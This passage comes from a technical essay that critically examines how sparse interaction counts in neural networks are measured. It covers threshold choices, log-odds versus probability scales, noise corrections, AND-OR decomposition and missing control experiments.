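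The case for sparsity is based on both the measurements and an upper limit on the count, which Ren, Gao and colleagues prove as their Theorem 3. Below, ū(m) is the average change in output when m units are visible. The proof relies on three assumptions.

The first is that interactions of more than M units have no effect. The stated reason is that a pattern of 100 words that disappears when any one word is missing would be too elaborate for a well-trained network to rely on. The experiments use ten units and set M to 9, so this removes only one of the 1,023 possible interactions, the one that involves all ten.

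The second is the monotonicity assumption, that ū(m) never falls as m increases.

The third limits how quickly the output may fall when units are hidden. For any m′ no larger than m, ū(m′) must be at least (m′/m)^p · ū(m), where p is a positive constant. Showing half of the units therefore preserves at least half of the average change in output if p is 1, and at least 35 percent if p is 1.5. The measured values of p for the three language models were about 0.9 to 1.5.

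The constant p is much larger for some tasks. Ren, Gao and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether a sequence of ten binary digits contained an odd or even number of ones, and p was between 9.9 and 19.7. When p is 9.9, the assumption requires half of the digits to preserve only about a thousandth of the change, so it hardly restricts the network.

A network can also be sparse without meeting the theorem's assumptions. If its output changes only when two particular words are both visible, it has exactly one interaction. But no single word has any effect on its own, so ū(1) is zero and the third assumption fails for every value of p.

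The proof begins by comparing larger sets of visible units with single units. The third assumption implies that ū(m) is at most m^p · ū(1). With ten units and p = 1.5, the full change in output is at most 32 times the average effect of a single unit. Since the interaction effects add up to the outputs, this bound limits A(k), the sum of all effects of order k.

However, A(k) can be small even if there are many strong effects, because positive and negative ones cancel. The theorem therefore uses η(k), the sum of the effects of order k divided by the sum of their absolute values. The total strength at that order is |A(k)| / |η(k)|. Each salient interaction accounts for at least τ of this total, so the number of salient interactions of order k, R(k), satisfies

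R(k) ≤ |A(k)| / (τ · |η(k)|).

Suppose the effects of all pairs add up to 0.6 and η is 0.3, so their total strength is 2. At a threshold of 0.05, at most 40 pairs can have a strength of at least 0.05. At a threshold of 0.025 the limit rises to 80, but ten units form only 45 pairs, so the limit has no effect.

The limit grows as 1/τ because it allows for the worst case, in which the total strength is divided into portions exactly as large as the threshold. Real strength curves can look very different. The exponential curve from the table has a total strength of 10.5, so lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the limit from 210 to 1,051, but the actual count rises only from 30 to 47.

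For the language models, the average limits of 184 to 293 are six or seven times the counts. That is close to the ratio on both the exponential curve (seven) and the 1/k curve (eight), so we can't use it to tell which shape is right. For the television news network, the limit was 229 at a threshold of 0.1, about four times the count.

At a threshold of 0.01, the limits for the language models would be five times higher, averaging 989 for OPT-1.3B, 1,466 for LLaMA-7B and 921 for Aquila-7B. Only 1,022 interactions of up to nine units exist, so the theorem would allow nearly every interaction to be salient. With ten units, it supports a claim of sparsity only at a fairly high threshold.

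The limit could be more useful for longer inputs. The number of possible interactions doubles with each additional unit, while the limit grows roughly as a power of n, provided that p stays small and that positive and negative effects don't cancel too much. But the language model experiments all used ten units, so they don't test this advantage.

### The tolerance in the 2026 version

Zhang and colleagues replaced the theorem with a new version in 2026. It no longer requires high-order interactions to vanish, and it replaces the condition on p with one on smoothness. The average output still has to rise as more units become visible, but the gain from one additional unit may differ from the next gain by at most C/n, where C is a constant. The new limit on the number of salient interactions is

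U = M / (η · ε).

M is now the smallest total that the net effects of the different orders can have while still reproducing the average outputs to within an error of ε, rather than the highest order. η still measures how much of the strength remains after positive and negative effects cancel, but it now covers all orders and both AND and OR interactions. The tolerance ε replaces the threshold τ.

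The average η was 0.376 for the language models and 0.247 for the image classifiers. It was above 0.1 for 96.6 percent of the language models' inputs and 86.9 percent of the image classifiers' inputs, so cancellation is moderate in most cases.

We can roughly estimate the limit from these figures. If we scale the full change in output to 1, the effects must add up to at least 1 − ε, and M must be at least that large. With the tolerance of 0.02 from Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the limit is at least 130 interactions for a language model with the average η and 198 for an image classifier. At an η of 0.1, it is at least 490. The new version therefore doesn't obviously give a lower limit than the old one, although it covers about twice as many possible effects. As in 2023, the measured averages are well below the limit.

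The limit is also at least as sensitive to the threshold as before. With η fixed, halving ε doubles the limit even if M stays the same, and M may increase because the effects have to match the outputs more closely.

Changing ε can change the effects themselves, because ε is both the cut-off for salient interactions and the largest error that the fit may leave. In the example with the output s + 0.01s², the full change in output is 11, and 2 percent of that is 0.22. Ten single-word effects of 1.078 each reproduce the output on every masked input to within 0.22, so the fit can omit all 45 pairs. Lowering the cut-off afterwards would not bring them back, so a researcher has to repeat the fit to count interactions at a smaller ε. A strength curve from such a fit can also show a gap between strong effects and zeros when the network has no such gap.

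The 2026 cut-off is 2 percent of the average output change, while the older relative threshold is 5 percent of the strongest interaction on an input. The two are equal when the strongest interaction is 40 percent of the average output change. If the strongest interaction is as large as the average output change, the new cut-off corresponds to a relative threshold of 2 percent. Ignoring the effect of the fit, the count would then be 40 instead of 30 on the exponential curve and 49 instead of 19 on the 1/k curve.

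## What does dividing by the strongest interaction do to the comparison?

The usual threshold is a fraction of the strongest effect on the same input, so it changes whenever that effect does. The threshold is relative because network outputs have no common scale. If every output doubles, every interaction effect and the threshold double too, so the count stays the same.

This can happen without any change in what a network decides. Suppose a network computes one score for each of two classes and converts the scores into probabilities. If we double both scores, the network still prefers the same class on every input, but its log odds double. A fixed threshold of 0.1 could then find more interactions in a network that makes exactly the same decisions. (With more than two classes, doubling the scores doesn't exactly double the log odds, so the correction is only approximate.)

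### The cost of a relative threshold

Suppose an input has one interaction with an effect of 10 and forty with an effect of 0.4 each. If the threshold is set at 5 percent of the strongest effect, it equals 0.5 and the count of salient interactions is 1. If the strongest effect falls to 6, the threshold falls to 0.3 and the count rises to 41, although the forty weaker interactions have not changed. All forty become salient when the strongest effect drops below 8.

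A lower count after training or pruning can therefore mean that weak interactions have disappeared, or only that one interaction has become stronger. The same ambiguity affects comparisons between inputs. Li and Zhang list the main interactions that a sentiment classifier uses on two sentences. The strongest has an effect of 2.56 on one sentence and 6.49 on the other, so the thresholds are 0.13 and 0.32. An effect of 0.2 multiplies the odds by 1.22 in either sentence but would be salient only in the first.

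This may also explain part of the large spread in the SQuAD counts. A sentence with no dominant interaction has a low threshold, so its count can be high even if its weak effects are no stronger than those in other sentences.

Ren, Gao and colleagues exclude some of the sentences where this could happen. They want to study only predictions that the model makes with some confidence, so they discard a sentence if showing the ten chosen words raises the log odds of the next word by less than a set minimum. This minimum is 1 for OPT-1.3B, 2 for LLaMA-7B and 3 for Aquila-7B, so the words have to multiply the odds by at least 2.7, 7.4 and 20 respectively.

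These different minimums weaken the comparison between the three models. If sentences with a larger output change tend to have a stronger top interaction, Aquila-7B's strict minimum raises its typical threshold and may lower its average count. The size of this effect is hard to guess without counts for the discarded sentences.

Normalisation can also affect conclusions about training. Zhang and colleagues trained a VGG-16 image classifier for 256 epochs, or passes through the training data, and measured its interactions during training. They divided the total strength at each order by the average over all orders because the network's outputs grow enormously as it trains. They report that the network first strengthens its low-order interactions and weakens its medium- and high-order ones.

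The divided strengths can't show that any interactions became weaker. Suppose the total strength of the low-order interactions grows from 2 to 6 while that of the high-order ones stays at 2. The high-order share then falls from a half to a quarter, even though the high-order interactions are as strong as before. Distinguishing this from a real decline requires the original strengths.

### Other ways to set the threshold

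A researcher could instead choose a fixed absolute threshold, or one based on the total output change, v(x) − v(masked x), where x is the complete input. The table applies these rules to the invented example. In the last column, every output of the original network is halved, so the effects are 5 and 0.2.

| Threshold | Strongest effect 10 | Strongest effect 6 | All outputs halved |
|---|---|---|---|
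| 5% of the strongest effect | 1 | 41 | 1 |
| Fixed at 0.3 | 41 | 41 | 1 |
| 2% of the total change, all effects positive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2% of the total change, half of the weak effects negative | 41 | 41 | 41 |

A fixed threshold keeps the required effect size constant. With a threshold of 0.3 in log odds, an interaction has to multiply or divide the odds by more than 1.35 to count. The forty weak interactions therefore count however large the strongest one is. But the rule fails when the output scale changes, as the last column shows.

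Ren, Gao and colleagues' theorem uses an absolute threshold, a small number well below the average output change, while their experiments use 5 percent of the strongest interaction's effect. The theorem still applies to the experiments because it holds for any positive threshold, but the measured limits also depend on the strongest interaction. For a given total strength, the limit falls as that interaction gets stronger.

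If the threshold is a fixed share of the total change on the same input, an interaction must contribute at least that share to be counted. This threshold adjusts to the output scale and often makes more sense than a share of the strongest effect, because the interactions are supposed to explain the total change. However, positive and negative effects can cancel. In the table, reversing the sign of twenty weak effects lowers the total change from 26 to 10 and the threshold from 0.52 to 0.2, so the count rises from 1 to 41. If an input's only effects were 5 and −4.9, the total change would be 0.1 and the threshold 0.002, so tiny fluctuations in the output could count as interactions.

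The 2 percent threshold that Zhang and colleagues use avoids most of this problem because it depends on the average size of the change over a dataset, so a few inputs with almost complete cancellation have little influence on it. It also adjusts to the scale of each model.

The disadvantage is that the count for one input depends on the other inputs in the dataset. Suppose the average change is 5 and the threshold is 0.1. If we replace half of the dataset with inputs whose average change is 15, the average rises to 10 and the threshold to 0.2. A sentence we kept may now have fewer salient interactions, although neither the sentence nor the model has changed.

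A shared absolute threshold seems best for comparing two versions of one network, such as before and after pruning, as long as the output scale stays similar. For networks with different scales, I would prefer to divide by the average output change rather than the strongest interaction, provided that all the networks process the same inputs. Someone still has to choose the number or percentage under any of these rules.

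### What averaged strength curves leave out

Dividing by the strongest effect also changes the published strength curves. Li and Zhang divide the effects on each input by the strongest one, sort them, and average the values at each position over all inputs. Ren, Gao and colleagues do the same and say the division is for "better visualization".

Dividing before averaging is useful because a few inputs with very large outputs could otherwise determine most of the curve. But because the interactions are sorted, a position on the averaged curve no longer refers to one interaction. The table illustrates this with two sentences from Li and Zhang, "It's just not very smart" and "It is not too fast and not too slow". Its shares and averages are calculated from the sentences' listed effects, assuming that the strongest effect listed is the strongest overall.

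| Position | First sentence: effect | Share of strongest | Second sentence: effect | Share of strongest | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not, very: −2.56 | 1.00 | first "not too": 6.49 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | just, not: −1.52 | 0.59 | second "not too": 4.87 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 3 | just, very: 0.95 | 0.37 | too: −3.33 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 4 | just, very, smart: 0.84 | 0.33 | not, slow: 1.59 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
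| 5 | not, smart: −0.77 | 0.30 | and, not: −1.16 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

The value of 0.44 at position 3 averages the pair "just" and "very" in one sentence with the single word "too" in the other, so it isn't the average strength of any one interaction. The division also reverses the order of the two sentences at positions 4 and 5, where the second sentence has stronger effects but they are smaller shares of its strongest interaction. The second sentence's curve falls more steeply, so it looks sparser.

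Ten inputs that all depend on the same strong interaction can have the same averaged curve as ten inputs that each depend on a different one. The curve is therefore evidence that each input has few strong interactions, but not that the network uses few overall. Li and Zhang needed the separate test with a dictionary of interactions for this reason.

Differences between inputs also disappear. Differences in scale are lost because every normalised curve starts at 1, whether the strongest effect is 0.1 or 10. A band containing, say, the middle 80 percent of the inputs would show how much the normalised curves vary, but not their original scale.

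In their 2026 plots, Zhang and colleagues instead pool the effects from all inputs to a model before sorting them. Since their threshold is the same for every input, dividing the number of effects above it by the number of inputs gives the exact average count per input. This doesn't hold for an averaged curve. But the pooled curve doesn't show how the strong effects are distributed among the inputs.

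### Log odds or probability

A relative threshold corrects for multiplying the outputs by a constant, but not for a switch from log odds to probability, which is nonlinear. The earlier example of two words that each triple the odds showed that such a switch can create an interaction. The new interaction can be stronger than either word's own effect. Suppose the log odds of the correct answer are −4 when everything is masked, and each of two words adds 2. Both words together add 4, so they don't interact in log odds.

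On the probability scale, the same outputs are 0.018 with no word visible, 0.119 with one and 0.500 with both. Each word alone adds 0.10, but together they add 0.48. The interaction is therefore 0.28, almost three times as strong as either single effect. At a threshold of 5 percent of the strongest effect, two effects are counted in log odds and three in probability.

The difference can be much larger with ten words. Suppose the log odds are −5 when everything is masked and each visible word adds 1, so the complete input has log odds of 5. Calculated from the log odds, there are ten equal single-word effects and no interactions between words, so the count is 10. Calculated from the probabilities, 592 of the 1,023 effects exceed 5 percent of the strongest, and none of those 592 is a single-word effect.

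The probability follows an S-shaped curve. The first and last words each raise it by only 0.011, while the words in the middle raise it by up to 0.23 each. Since the words are interchangeable, all interactions between the same number of words have the same effect, which we calculate by repeatedly taking differences between neighbouring outputs. These differences become large for sets of seven to nine words because they have to reproduce the bends in the curve. Sets of eight and nine words have the strongest effects, with a magnitude of 0.28.

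The example doesn't prove that log odds are always the right scale. Suppose the probability is 0.1 with everything masked, and revealing either of two words adds 0.2, while revealing both adds 0.4. The interaction is zero in probability, but in log odds each word alone has an effect of 1.35 and the interaction is −0.50. The choice depends on which scale we expect separate contributions to add up on.

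The studies by Li and Zhang, by Ren, Gao and colleagues, and by Zhang and colleagues all use log odds for their classifiers and language models. Li and Zhang mention that other researchers have used the probability or the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The only reason they give for their choice is that they follow an earlier paper from their group, which Ren, Gao and colleagues also cite. Zhang and colleagues say one could also use the logit, the raw score for a class before the network converts its scores into probabilities.

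A better argument for log odds is that independent pieces of evidence add on this scale, whereas probabilities must level off because they cannot exceed 1. Many networks also compute their final scores as weighted sums. Log odds are therefore a natural scale for testing whether a network does more than add evidence.

But log odds also magnify small differences between almost certain predictions. Raising a probability from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 2.3 to the log odds, about as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.91. So an interaction that makes a confident network slightly more confident can become the strongest one on the input and push weaker interactions below a relative threshold.

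Using logits, the model's raw scores, would also change what the interactions measure. A word that raises the logits of several wrong answers without changing the correct answer's logit still lowers the correct answer's log odds. The published counts therefore describe sparsity in log odds and might differ on another scale.

### Does the empty set enter the maximum?

The formula for an interaction effect also gives a value for the empty set of units. If a researcher calculates the effects from the changes u, this value is zero. If they use the outputs v directly, it is v(∅), the output when everything is masked. This number is not an interaction between parts of the input, but it could be the largest value and so determine the relative threshold.

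Ren, Gao and colleagues avoid the problem by subtracting v(∅) from every output. Zhang and colleagues don't base their threshold on the strongest effect, and they describe their interactions as combinations of at least one unit. Li and Zhang, however, define effects using v and include the empty set when they add up the effects to get the output. They then divide by the maximum over all sets, without excluding the empty one. Taken literally, their formula means the threshold can be based on the fully masked output.

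The released code doesn't show whether the empty set was included when the maximum was taken. The instructions for the code by Ren, Li and colleagues, a related project from the same group, describe an array of 2^n effects, one for each set, including the empty set. They don't mention whether the code removes the empty set's effect before taking a maximum. Even if it does, Li and Zhang may have handled it differently in their own code.

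Including the empty set could make a network look sparser than it is. Suppose a language model gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 50,000 when everything is masked, which corresponds to log odds of −10.8. If the strongest real interaction has an effect of 3, the threshold should be 0.15, but the empty set would raise it to 0.54. All interactions with effects between these values would be left out of the count. Including the empty set can increase the count by at most one, the empty set itself, because it never lowers the threshold.

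Including the empty set when finding the strongest interaction would also make the count depend on any constant added to the outputs. Adding 5 to every output changes the empty set's value by 5, and possibly the threshold, but leaves the values for all other sets unchanged.

Li and Zhang's range of 20 to 80 could therefore be too low, particularly for networks with a large positive or negative output on a fully masked input. Their finding that the strength curves fall steeply probably still holds, because Ren, Gao and colleagues drew new curves for many of the same networks after subtracting v(∅), and the interactions were still sparse. Recalculating the original counts without the empty set would show whether the range needs correcting.

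## How much do noise removal and the choice of interaction type lower the count?

Researchers use a threshold to sort effects they have already calculated, but much of the Shanghai group's work also changes the effects before counting them. The group corrects the network's outputs slightly, divides each output between AND and OR interactions, and in some experiments adjusts the masking values. It chooses all these adjustments to make the effects sparser, so a low count could be partly due to the adjustments rather than the network.

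### How small fluctuations become strong interactions

An effect of order k is a sum of 2^k outputs with alternating signs. Suppose each output deviates slightly from a simple pattern, and the deviations are independent with standard deviation s. Their variances add regardless of sign, so the noise in the effect has a variance of 2^k · s² and a standard deviation of s · 2^(k/2). *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs*, by Chen, Lou and colleagues, derives this for both AND and OR interactions. The standard deviation is 1.4s for a single unit and 32s for a set of ten.

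Noise here means irregular differences in the network's output across masked inputs. It doesn't refer to differences between repeated runs, because a trained network normally gives the same output for the same masked input.

Take ten units, a strongest effect of 3 and noise with s = 0.01 in log odds, which is enough to move a probability from 0.5 to 0.5025. The usual relative threshold is then 0.15. If the noise follows a normal distribution and all the other effects are really zero, we can calculate how many of them exceed the threshold anyway:

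| Order | Number of sets | Standard deviation of the noise | Share above 0.15 | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 385 | 0.014–0.040 | almost 0 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.057 | 0.8% | 2.0 |
| 6 | 210 | 0.080 | 6.1% | 12.8 |
| 7 | 120 | 0.113 | 18.5% | 22.2 |
| 8 | 45 | 0.160 | 34.9% | 15.7 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.226 | 50.7% | 5.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.320 | 63.9% | 0.6 |

The total is about 58 interactions, more than the average of 51 for LLaMA-7B on SQuAD. A network with a single real interaction could therefore look as complex as a language model. Nearly all the false interactions would involve six or more units.

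The number of false interactions is very sensitive to the noise level s. Halving the noise gives about 6 false interactions, and doubling it gives about 231. The number also rises quickly with the number of input units n. With 15 units and the original noise, about 9,700 of the 32,767 possible interactions would exceed the same threshold.

The calculation depends on the deviations being independent. If every output with the word "very" visible were 0.01 too high, the effect of "very" would change by 0.01 and no other effect would change. In real networks, the deviations are probably partly correlated, because two masked inputs that differ by one word are likely to have similar deviations.

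Independent noise would also make typical strengths grow by a factor of 1.4 with each additional unit in a set. Ren, Gao and colleagues plotted strength by order for their three language models and found the opposite, with high-order effects usually close to zero. If those effects were calculated directly from the formula, without correction, they are good evidence that the models had little independent noise.

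The average count of 29 for OPT-1.3B supports the same conclusion. Independent noise alone would produce 29 interactions if it were only 0.26 percent of the strongest effect. If the researchers didn't correct the outputs first, the fluctuations on a typical sentence must have been smaller than 0.26 percent or far from independent.

### Correcting the outputs before counting

To remove noise, *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, a technical note by Li and Zhang, adds a small, separate correction to the output on every masked input. An optimiser chooses the corrections that minimise the sum of all absolute interaction effects. The note suggests limiting each correction to 5 percent of the total output change, |v(x) − v(masked x)|. With ten input units, there are 1,024 corrections to choose.

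Chen and colleagues use a limit of 2 percent of the same change, and Zhang and colleagues allow an error of 2 percent of the average change over all inputs. If the total change is 5, a limit of 5 percent allows corrections of up to 0.25, and a limit of 2 percent allows corrections of up to 0.1. These maximum corrections are 25 and 10 times the standard deviation in the noise example, so corrections within either limit can easily remove all 58 false interactions.

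The corrections can do this because the formula magnifies them as it magnifies noise. The effect of all ten units is a signed sum of 1,024 outputs, so moving each output by 0.001 in the right direction changes the effect by more than 1.

Suppose a network's input has ten words, and its output rises by 3 when one particular word is visible. The output is also 0.01 higher when the number of visible words is even and 0.01 lower when it is odd. This ripple gives the set of all ten words an effect of 10.24, more than three times that of the one word. The threshold is then 0.51, and 387 interactions exceed it. Correcting each output by 0.01, a third of a percent of the total change, removes the ripple and reduces the count to 1.

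Corrections of 0.01 can erase an effect of 10.24 because the ripple never changed an output by more than 0.01, although the formula described it with large effects that almost cancelled. The retained effects still reproduce every masked output to within the limit.

A high-order interaction that matters is much harder to erase. Suppose the output stays at 0 until all ten words are visible, then jumps to 3. Corrections of 0.003 to each output could bring the ten-word effect to zero, but they would create effects for all the smaller sets of words and raise the total strength from 3 to about 170. An optimiser that minimises the total strength would therefore keep the ten-word interaction, perhaps slightly weakened.

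This defence is strong, but it applies only to the outputs, not to the differences between them. The influence of a word in a given context is the difference between the output with the word visible and the output with it masked. If each output can be off by 5 percent of the total change, the difference can be off by 10 percent. With a total change of 5, a word that raises the output by 0.5 in some context could appear to do nothing there. Corrections within the limit can also remove weak but systematic patterns, such as the 45 pair effects in the earlier example of a slightly curved sum. The optimiser can't distinguish such a pattern from noise because it uses only the size of the deviation and how much a correction reduces the total strength.

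Chen and colleagues checked the corrected effects on two versions of BERT, a language model that they had trained further to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They compared the real output on each masked sentence with the sum of all the relevant effects. The close match they found was guaranteed, because this sum equals the corrected output exactly and the method limits the correction to 2 percent. A test with only the salient interactions is more informative, and they ran one on sentences of 15 tokens.

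Basing the limit on the same input's total change also causes a problem. In the earlier example of two strong effects that nearly cancel, a 2 percent limit would allow corrections of only 0.002. Noise of 0.01 would then mostly remain and could make the count jump for reasons unrelated to how the network reasons.

### Dividing the output into AND and OR parts

An explanation with both AND and OR interactions needs a rule for which part of the output each type should explain. The group's method writes

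v_and(T) = ½ v(T) + γ(T) and v_or(T) = ½ v(T) − γ(T)

for every set T of visible units. It applies the AND formula to v_and and the OR formula to v_or. The numbers γ(T) are free, one for each masked input, because they cancel when the two parts are added. Ten units therefore bring 1,024 free parameters and, with the empty sets included, 2^11 = 2,048 effects instead of 1,024. The optimiser chooses the γ(T) that minimise the sum of all the absolute AND and OR effects.

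Suppose the output rises by 1 when at least one of five words is visible. With every γ(T) at zero, the AND half of the output needs 31 effects of strength 0.5 and the OR half needs one, giving 32 interactions with a total strength of 16. If γ(T) is −½ v(T), the whole output moves to the OR part, leaving a single effect of 1. This reduction from 32 interactions to 1 is a real simplification because every output stays the same, unlike a correction that hides part of the behaviour.

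Chen and colleagues give a less extreme case, a sum of four logical terms: "1 and 2 and 3", "2 and 3", "3 and 4", and "4 or 5". Representing this sum takes four effects with AND and OR interactions, but six with AND interactions alone, because "4 or 5" becomes an effect for 4, an effect for 5, and a negative effect for the pair.

The optimiser doesn't minimise the count, though. Suppose two words each raise the output by 1 alone and by 1.5 together. AND interactions describe this with effects of 1, 1 and −0.5, a total strength of 2.5. Another description uses single-word effects of 0.5 each and an OR effect of 0.5 for the pair, a total of 1.5. The loss is lower for the second description, but both contain three interactions. The pair has a negative AND effect in the first description and a positive OR effect in the second, although the network is the same.

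The loss can even leave the count too high. AND and OR interactions are identical for a single unit, so an effect of 1 can appear as one interaction of strength 1 or as two of strength 0.5. Both versions have the same total strength, so merging the two interactions doesn't reduce the loss. Li and Zhang's technical note recommends starting the search with all the free parameters at zero, which gives the version with two interactions. A network that only adds the contributions of ten words would then have a count of 20 unless the researcher merges the duplicates before counting.

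The free parameters also make it less certain which interactions are selected. Chen and colleagues ran the sparsity search twice on the same BERT model and sentence, with different starting values for γ. Only 21 percent of the 100 strongest interactions of each type were the same in both runs. If the sentence had ten units, two random selections of 100 interactions would overlap by about 10 percent.

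This result probably understates how well the two runs agree on the strongest interactions. One hundred of each type is far more than the published counts, so many of the selected interactions may have been weak, and small differences can change which weak ones make the list. The two runs could also have very similar counts, since Chen and colleagues describe the solutions as having similar loss values. But if another run on the same network can produce a rather different list, it is hard to read the interactions as a list of patterns inside the network.

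### What the comparison with plain AND interactions found

Chen and colleagues compared three methods on the same networks. The first used plain AND interactions computed from the formula, the second used the AND-OR division with the sparsity loss just described, and the third, their own, added a preference for interactions that two networks share. They tested two BERT models on film reviews, LLaMA and OPT-1.3B on SQuAD, and two image classifiers on handwritten digits. They then plotted the logarithm of the interaction strengths from strongest to weakest.

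The paper gave both AND-OR methods the same kind of learned corrections to make the comparison fair. It reports that most interactions had negligible effects and that the new method "reduced the sparsity a bit" compared with the older one. The networks hadn't changed, so the difference came entirely from the loss.

The comparison with plain AND interactions is harder to interpret because those effects apparently came straight from the formula, without corrections. A difference between the curves could therefore come from the OR interactions, from noise removal or from both. Chen and colleagues also discuss the curves without giving counts, so the experiment doesn't show how many interactions the AND-OR division typically removes.

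A better test would count interactions on the same inputs using AND interactions alone and using both types, each with and without corrections. All four counts should use the same absolute threshold, because the optimiser can change the strongest effect.

The missing numbers also affect how we read Li and Zhang's original range of 20 to 80. In describing that experiment, Li and Zhang say that separating out OR interactions can further optimise the effects "to pursue higher sparsity", but they don't make clear whether the published range includes this step. If it does, the older counts include OR as well as AND interactions and are drawn from twice as many possible interactions.

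Chen and colleagues' loss mainly penalises the stronger of the two networks' effects for each set of units, so if one network has a strong interaction, giving the other the same interaction adds little to the penalty. They found a larger overlap between networks with this loss. Because the loss is designed to produce overlap, the result is evidence of common patterns only to the extent that the overlap exceeds what the loss could produce between unrelated networks.

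### Learned masking values

Ren, Li and colleagues also made the effects sparser by slightly adjusting the masking values, which started at the data average for tables and text and at black pixels for handwritten digits.

Unlike the AND-OR division, this changes the outputs themselves. Suppose the output is the product of ten numbers that all equal 1 on the original input. If masking a unit changes its number to b, a set of k units has an effect of (1 − b)^k · b^(10 − k).

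| Masking value b | Interactions above 5% of the strongest |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,023, all equally strong |
| 0.1 | 11 |
| 0.04 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 |

With b = 0, the output is zero until all ten units are visible, so there is only one interaction. With b = 0.5, each unit doubles the output when it becomes visible, and every possible set of units has the same effect. Lowering b slightly, from 0.1 to 0.04, reduces the count from 11 to 1.

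The value that gives the sparsest interactions isn't necessarily the best one for representing a missing unit. If the numbers in the dataset average 0.5, 0.5 is the natural choice for a unit that carries no information, while a row of zeros might be a very unusual input. Ren, Li and colleagues limit how far each value can move so that it still represents a missing unit.

To test the method, they recalculated the effects at several stages of learning the masking values and, each time, counted the fewest patterns that accounted for more than 70 percent of the effects. This number fell significantly as learning progressed. This cutoff is more lenient than the usual threshold because it leaves up to 30 percent of the effects unexplained, so the result can't be converted into a drop in the published counts.

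Still, learned masking values give the optimiser much less freedom than the other adjustments. A table with ten columns has ten masking values to learn, compared with 1,024 corrections and 1,024 values of γ. Ten small changes are unlikely to make an arbitrary set of 1,024 outputs look sparse, but they could reveal a simple structure that the original masking values obscured, as in the product example. Not every newer count depends on learning these values, since Zhang and colleagues used a fixed baseline for images.

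### Sparse in one description and dense in another

Even without an optimiser, the type of interaction determines which networks look sparse, because a rule that is simple under the AND formula can be complicated under the OR formula, and vice versa. The AND formula describes what happens when units are added to a fully masked input, and the OR formula describes what happens when units are removed from the complete input.

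Fourier coefficients offer a third description. They treat the output as a sum of patterns that switch between +1 and −1. For a set S, the pattern χ_S(T) is +1 if an even number of the units in S are masked and −1 if an odd number are. The Fourier coefficient of S is

c(S) = the average of v(T) · χ_S(T) over all 2^n sets T of visible units.

The sum of c(S) · χ_S(T) over all sets S, including the empty one, equals the output v(T). Like the AND description, the Fourier description uses 2^n numbers for 2^n outputs, so it is just as complete.

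An output that rises by 1 only when five particular units are all visible has one AND interaction. To get its Fourier coefficients, we write the rule as a product of five factors (1 + x)/2, where x is +1 for a visible unit and −1 for a masked one. Multiplying out gives 32 terms, each with a coefficient of 1/32. The table compares this rule with three others on five units. Only the Fourier column includes the empty set, which corresponds to the constant term.

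| Rule for the output | AND interactions | OR interactions | Fourier coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if all five units are visible | 1 | 31 | 32 |
| 1 if at least one is visible | 31 | 1 | 32 |
| +1 if an odd number are visible, −1 if even | 31 | 31 | 1 |
| the number of visible units | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Counting Fourier coefficients makes the odd-even rule look like the simplest of the four and the five-way AND like one of the most complex, while counting AND interactions reverses this. Only the plain sum is fairly sparse in every column.

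The growth of noise with order also depends on the interaction type. A Fourier coefficient is an average of 2^n signed outputs, so when n is ten, independent noise of 0.01 in the outputs adds only about 0.0003 (0.01/32) to each coefficient. The five-way AND has Fourier coefficients of 0.031, about 100 times the noise. Its single AND effect of 1 is only about 18 times the noise of 0.057 in that effect. The AND description is therefore shorter here but more sensitive to small fluctuations.

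The best reason to prefer AND and OR interactions is that people can understand them. "These three words together lower the score" makes sense as an explanation, but a term that changes sign each time another word is removed does not. Zhang and colleagues accept that AND-OR interactions "are not the only possible representation" and describe their method as projecting the network's patterns onto these interactions. This is a more modest claim than that the network itself consists of a few dozen symbolic patterns. A low count then means that a few AND-OR interactions are enough to describe the network's outputs, which is still an interesting finding because many possible functions would need many more.

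### A control for the optimiser

A researcher could test how much of the sparsity comes from the procedure by applying it to outputs without learned patterns, with the same number of units, corrections, AND-OR loss and threshold rule. If 50 salient interactions remain for a trained network and 600 for this control, the low count is at least partly due to the network. If about 50 also remain for the control, the low count is due more to the procedure.

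The simplest control replaces the network's outputs with 1,024 unrelated random numbers. Under the plain AND formula, roughly two thirds of the 1,023 effects then exceed the usual threshold. An AND-OR division can lower this number, but no division can reproduce unrelated outputs exactly with only a few dozen nonzero effects, because that leaves too few adjustable numbers. Small corrections are unlikely to make much difference, because the random differences between outputs would be far larger than 2 percent of their range.

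A trained network would therefore probably look much sparser than random numbers. The 100 largest Fourier coefficients of random outputs would explain about 43 percent of their variance, while the 100 strongest interactions in the 2026 study explained 99.7 percent. This comparison is rough because the interactions come from a different and larger set of candidates, but the gap is too large for the optimiser alone to explain.

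Comparison with random numbers is a weak test, because almost any smooth function would look sparser, including one that has learned nothing. A harder test would shuffle a trained network's outputs only among masked inputs with the same number of visible units. This keeps the average output for each number of visible units, and so preserves the monotonicity and smoothness that the 2026 theorem assumes, but it removes the connection between the outputs and particular words. If the real outputs are much sparser than the shuffled ones, the sparsity depends on which words are visible and not just on how many.

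Untrained networks would be the most informative control. They have the same architecture as trained networks and may respond smoothly to masking, but have learned no patterns from data. Ren, Gao and colleagues claim that sparsity comes from the task, not the architecture. If they are right, an untrained network should have clearly more salient interactions than the same network after training. Finding equally few in both would mean that their explanation is wrong, or at least incomplete.

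None of the three controls appears in the accounts of these experiments, and perhaps nobody has run them with the full AND-OR procedure. In the nearest test, Ren, Li and colleagues created 100 random functions from sums and products, such as x₁ + x₂x₃, with ten inputs and 10 to 100 terms each. The AND formula recovered the effects with an average similarity of 1.00. The matching theorem guarantees this result, because each function was already a sum of AND patterns. The test confirms that the method finds existing patterns, but it doesn't measure how many the optimised version reports when there are none.

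An untrained-network control should take little extra work. Zhang and colleagues already calculated AND-OR interactions on 200 images at different stages of training VGG-16, but they don't report the number of salient interactions. Repeating the calculation before the first training step, and reporting the count at every stage, would show whether sparsity develops during training or is there from the start.

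## What happens to interactions when input units are merged or left out?

Noise removal and the AND-OR division change the interaction effects but keep the same input units. The effects also change when a researcher merges two words into a phrase or studies only some of the words in a text. In both cases, exact rules connect the old effects to the new ones for any network.

### The merging rule

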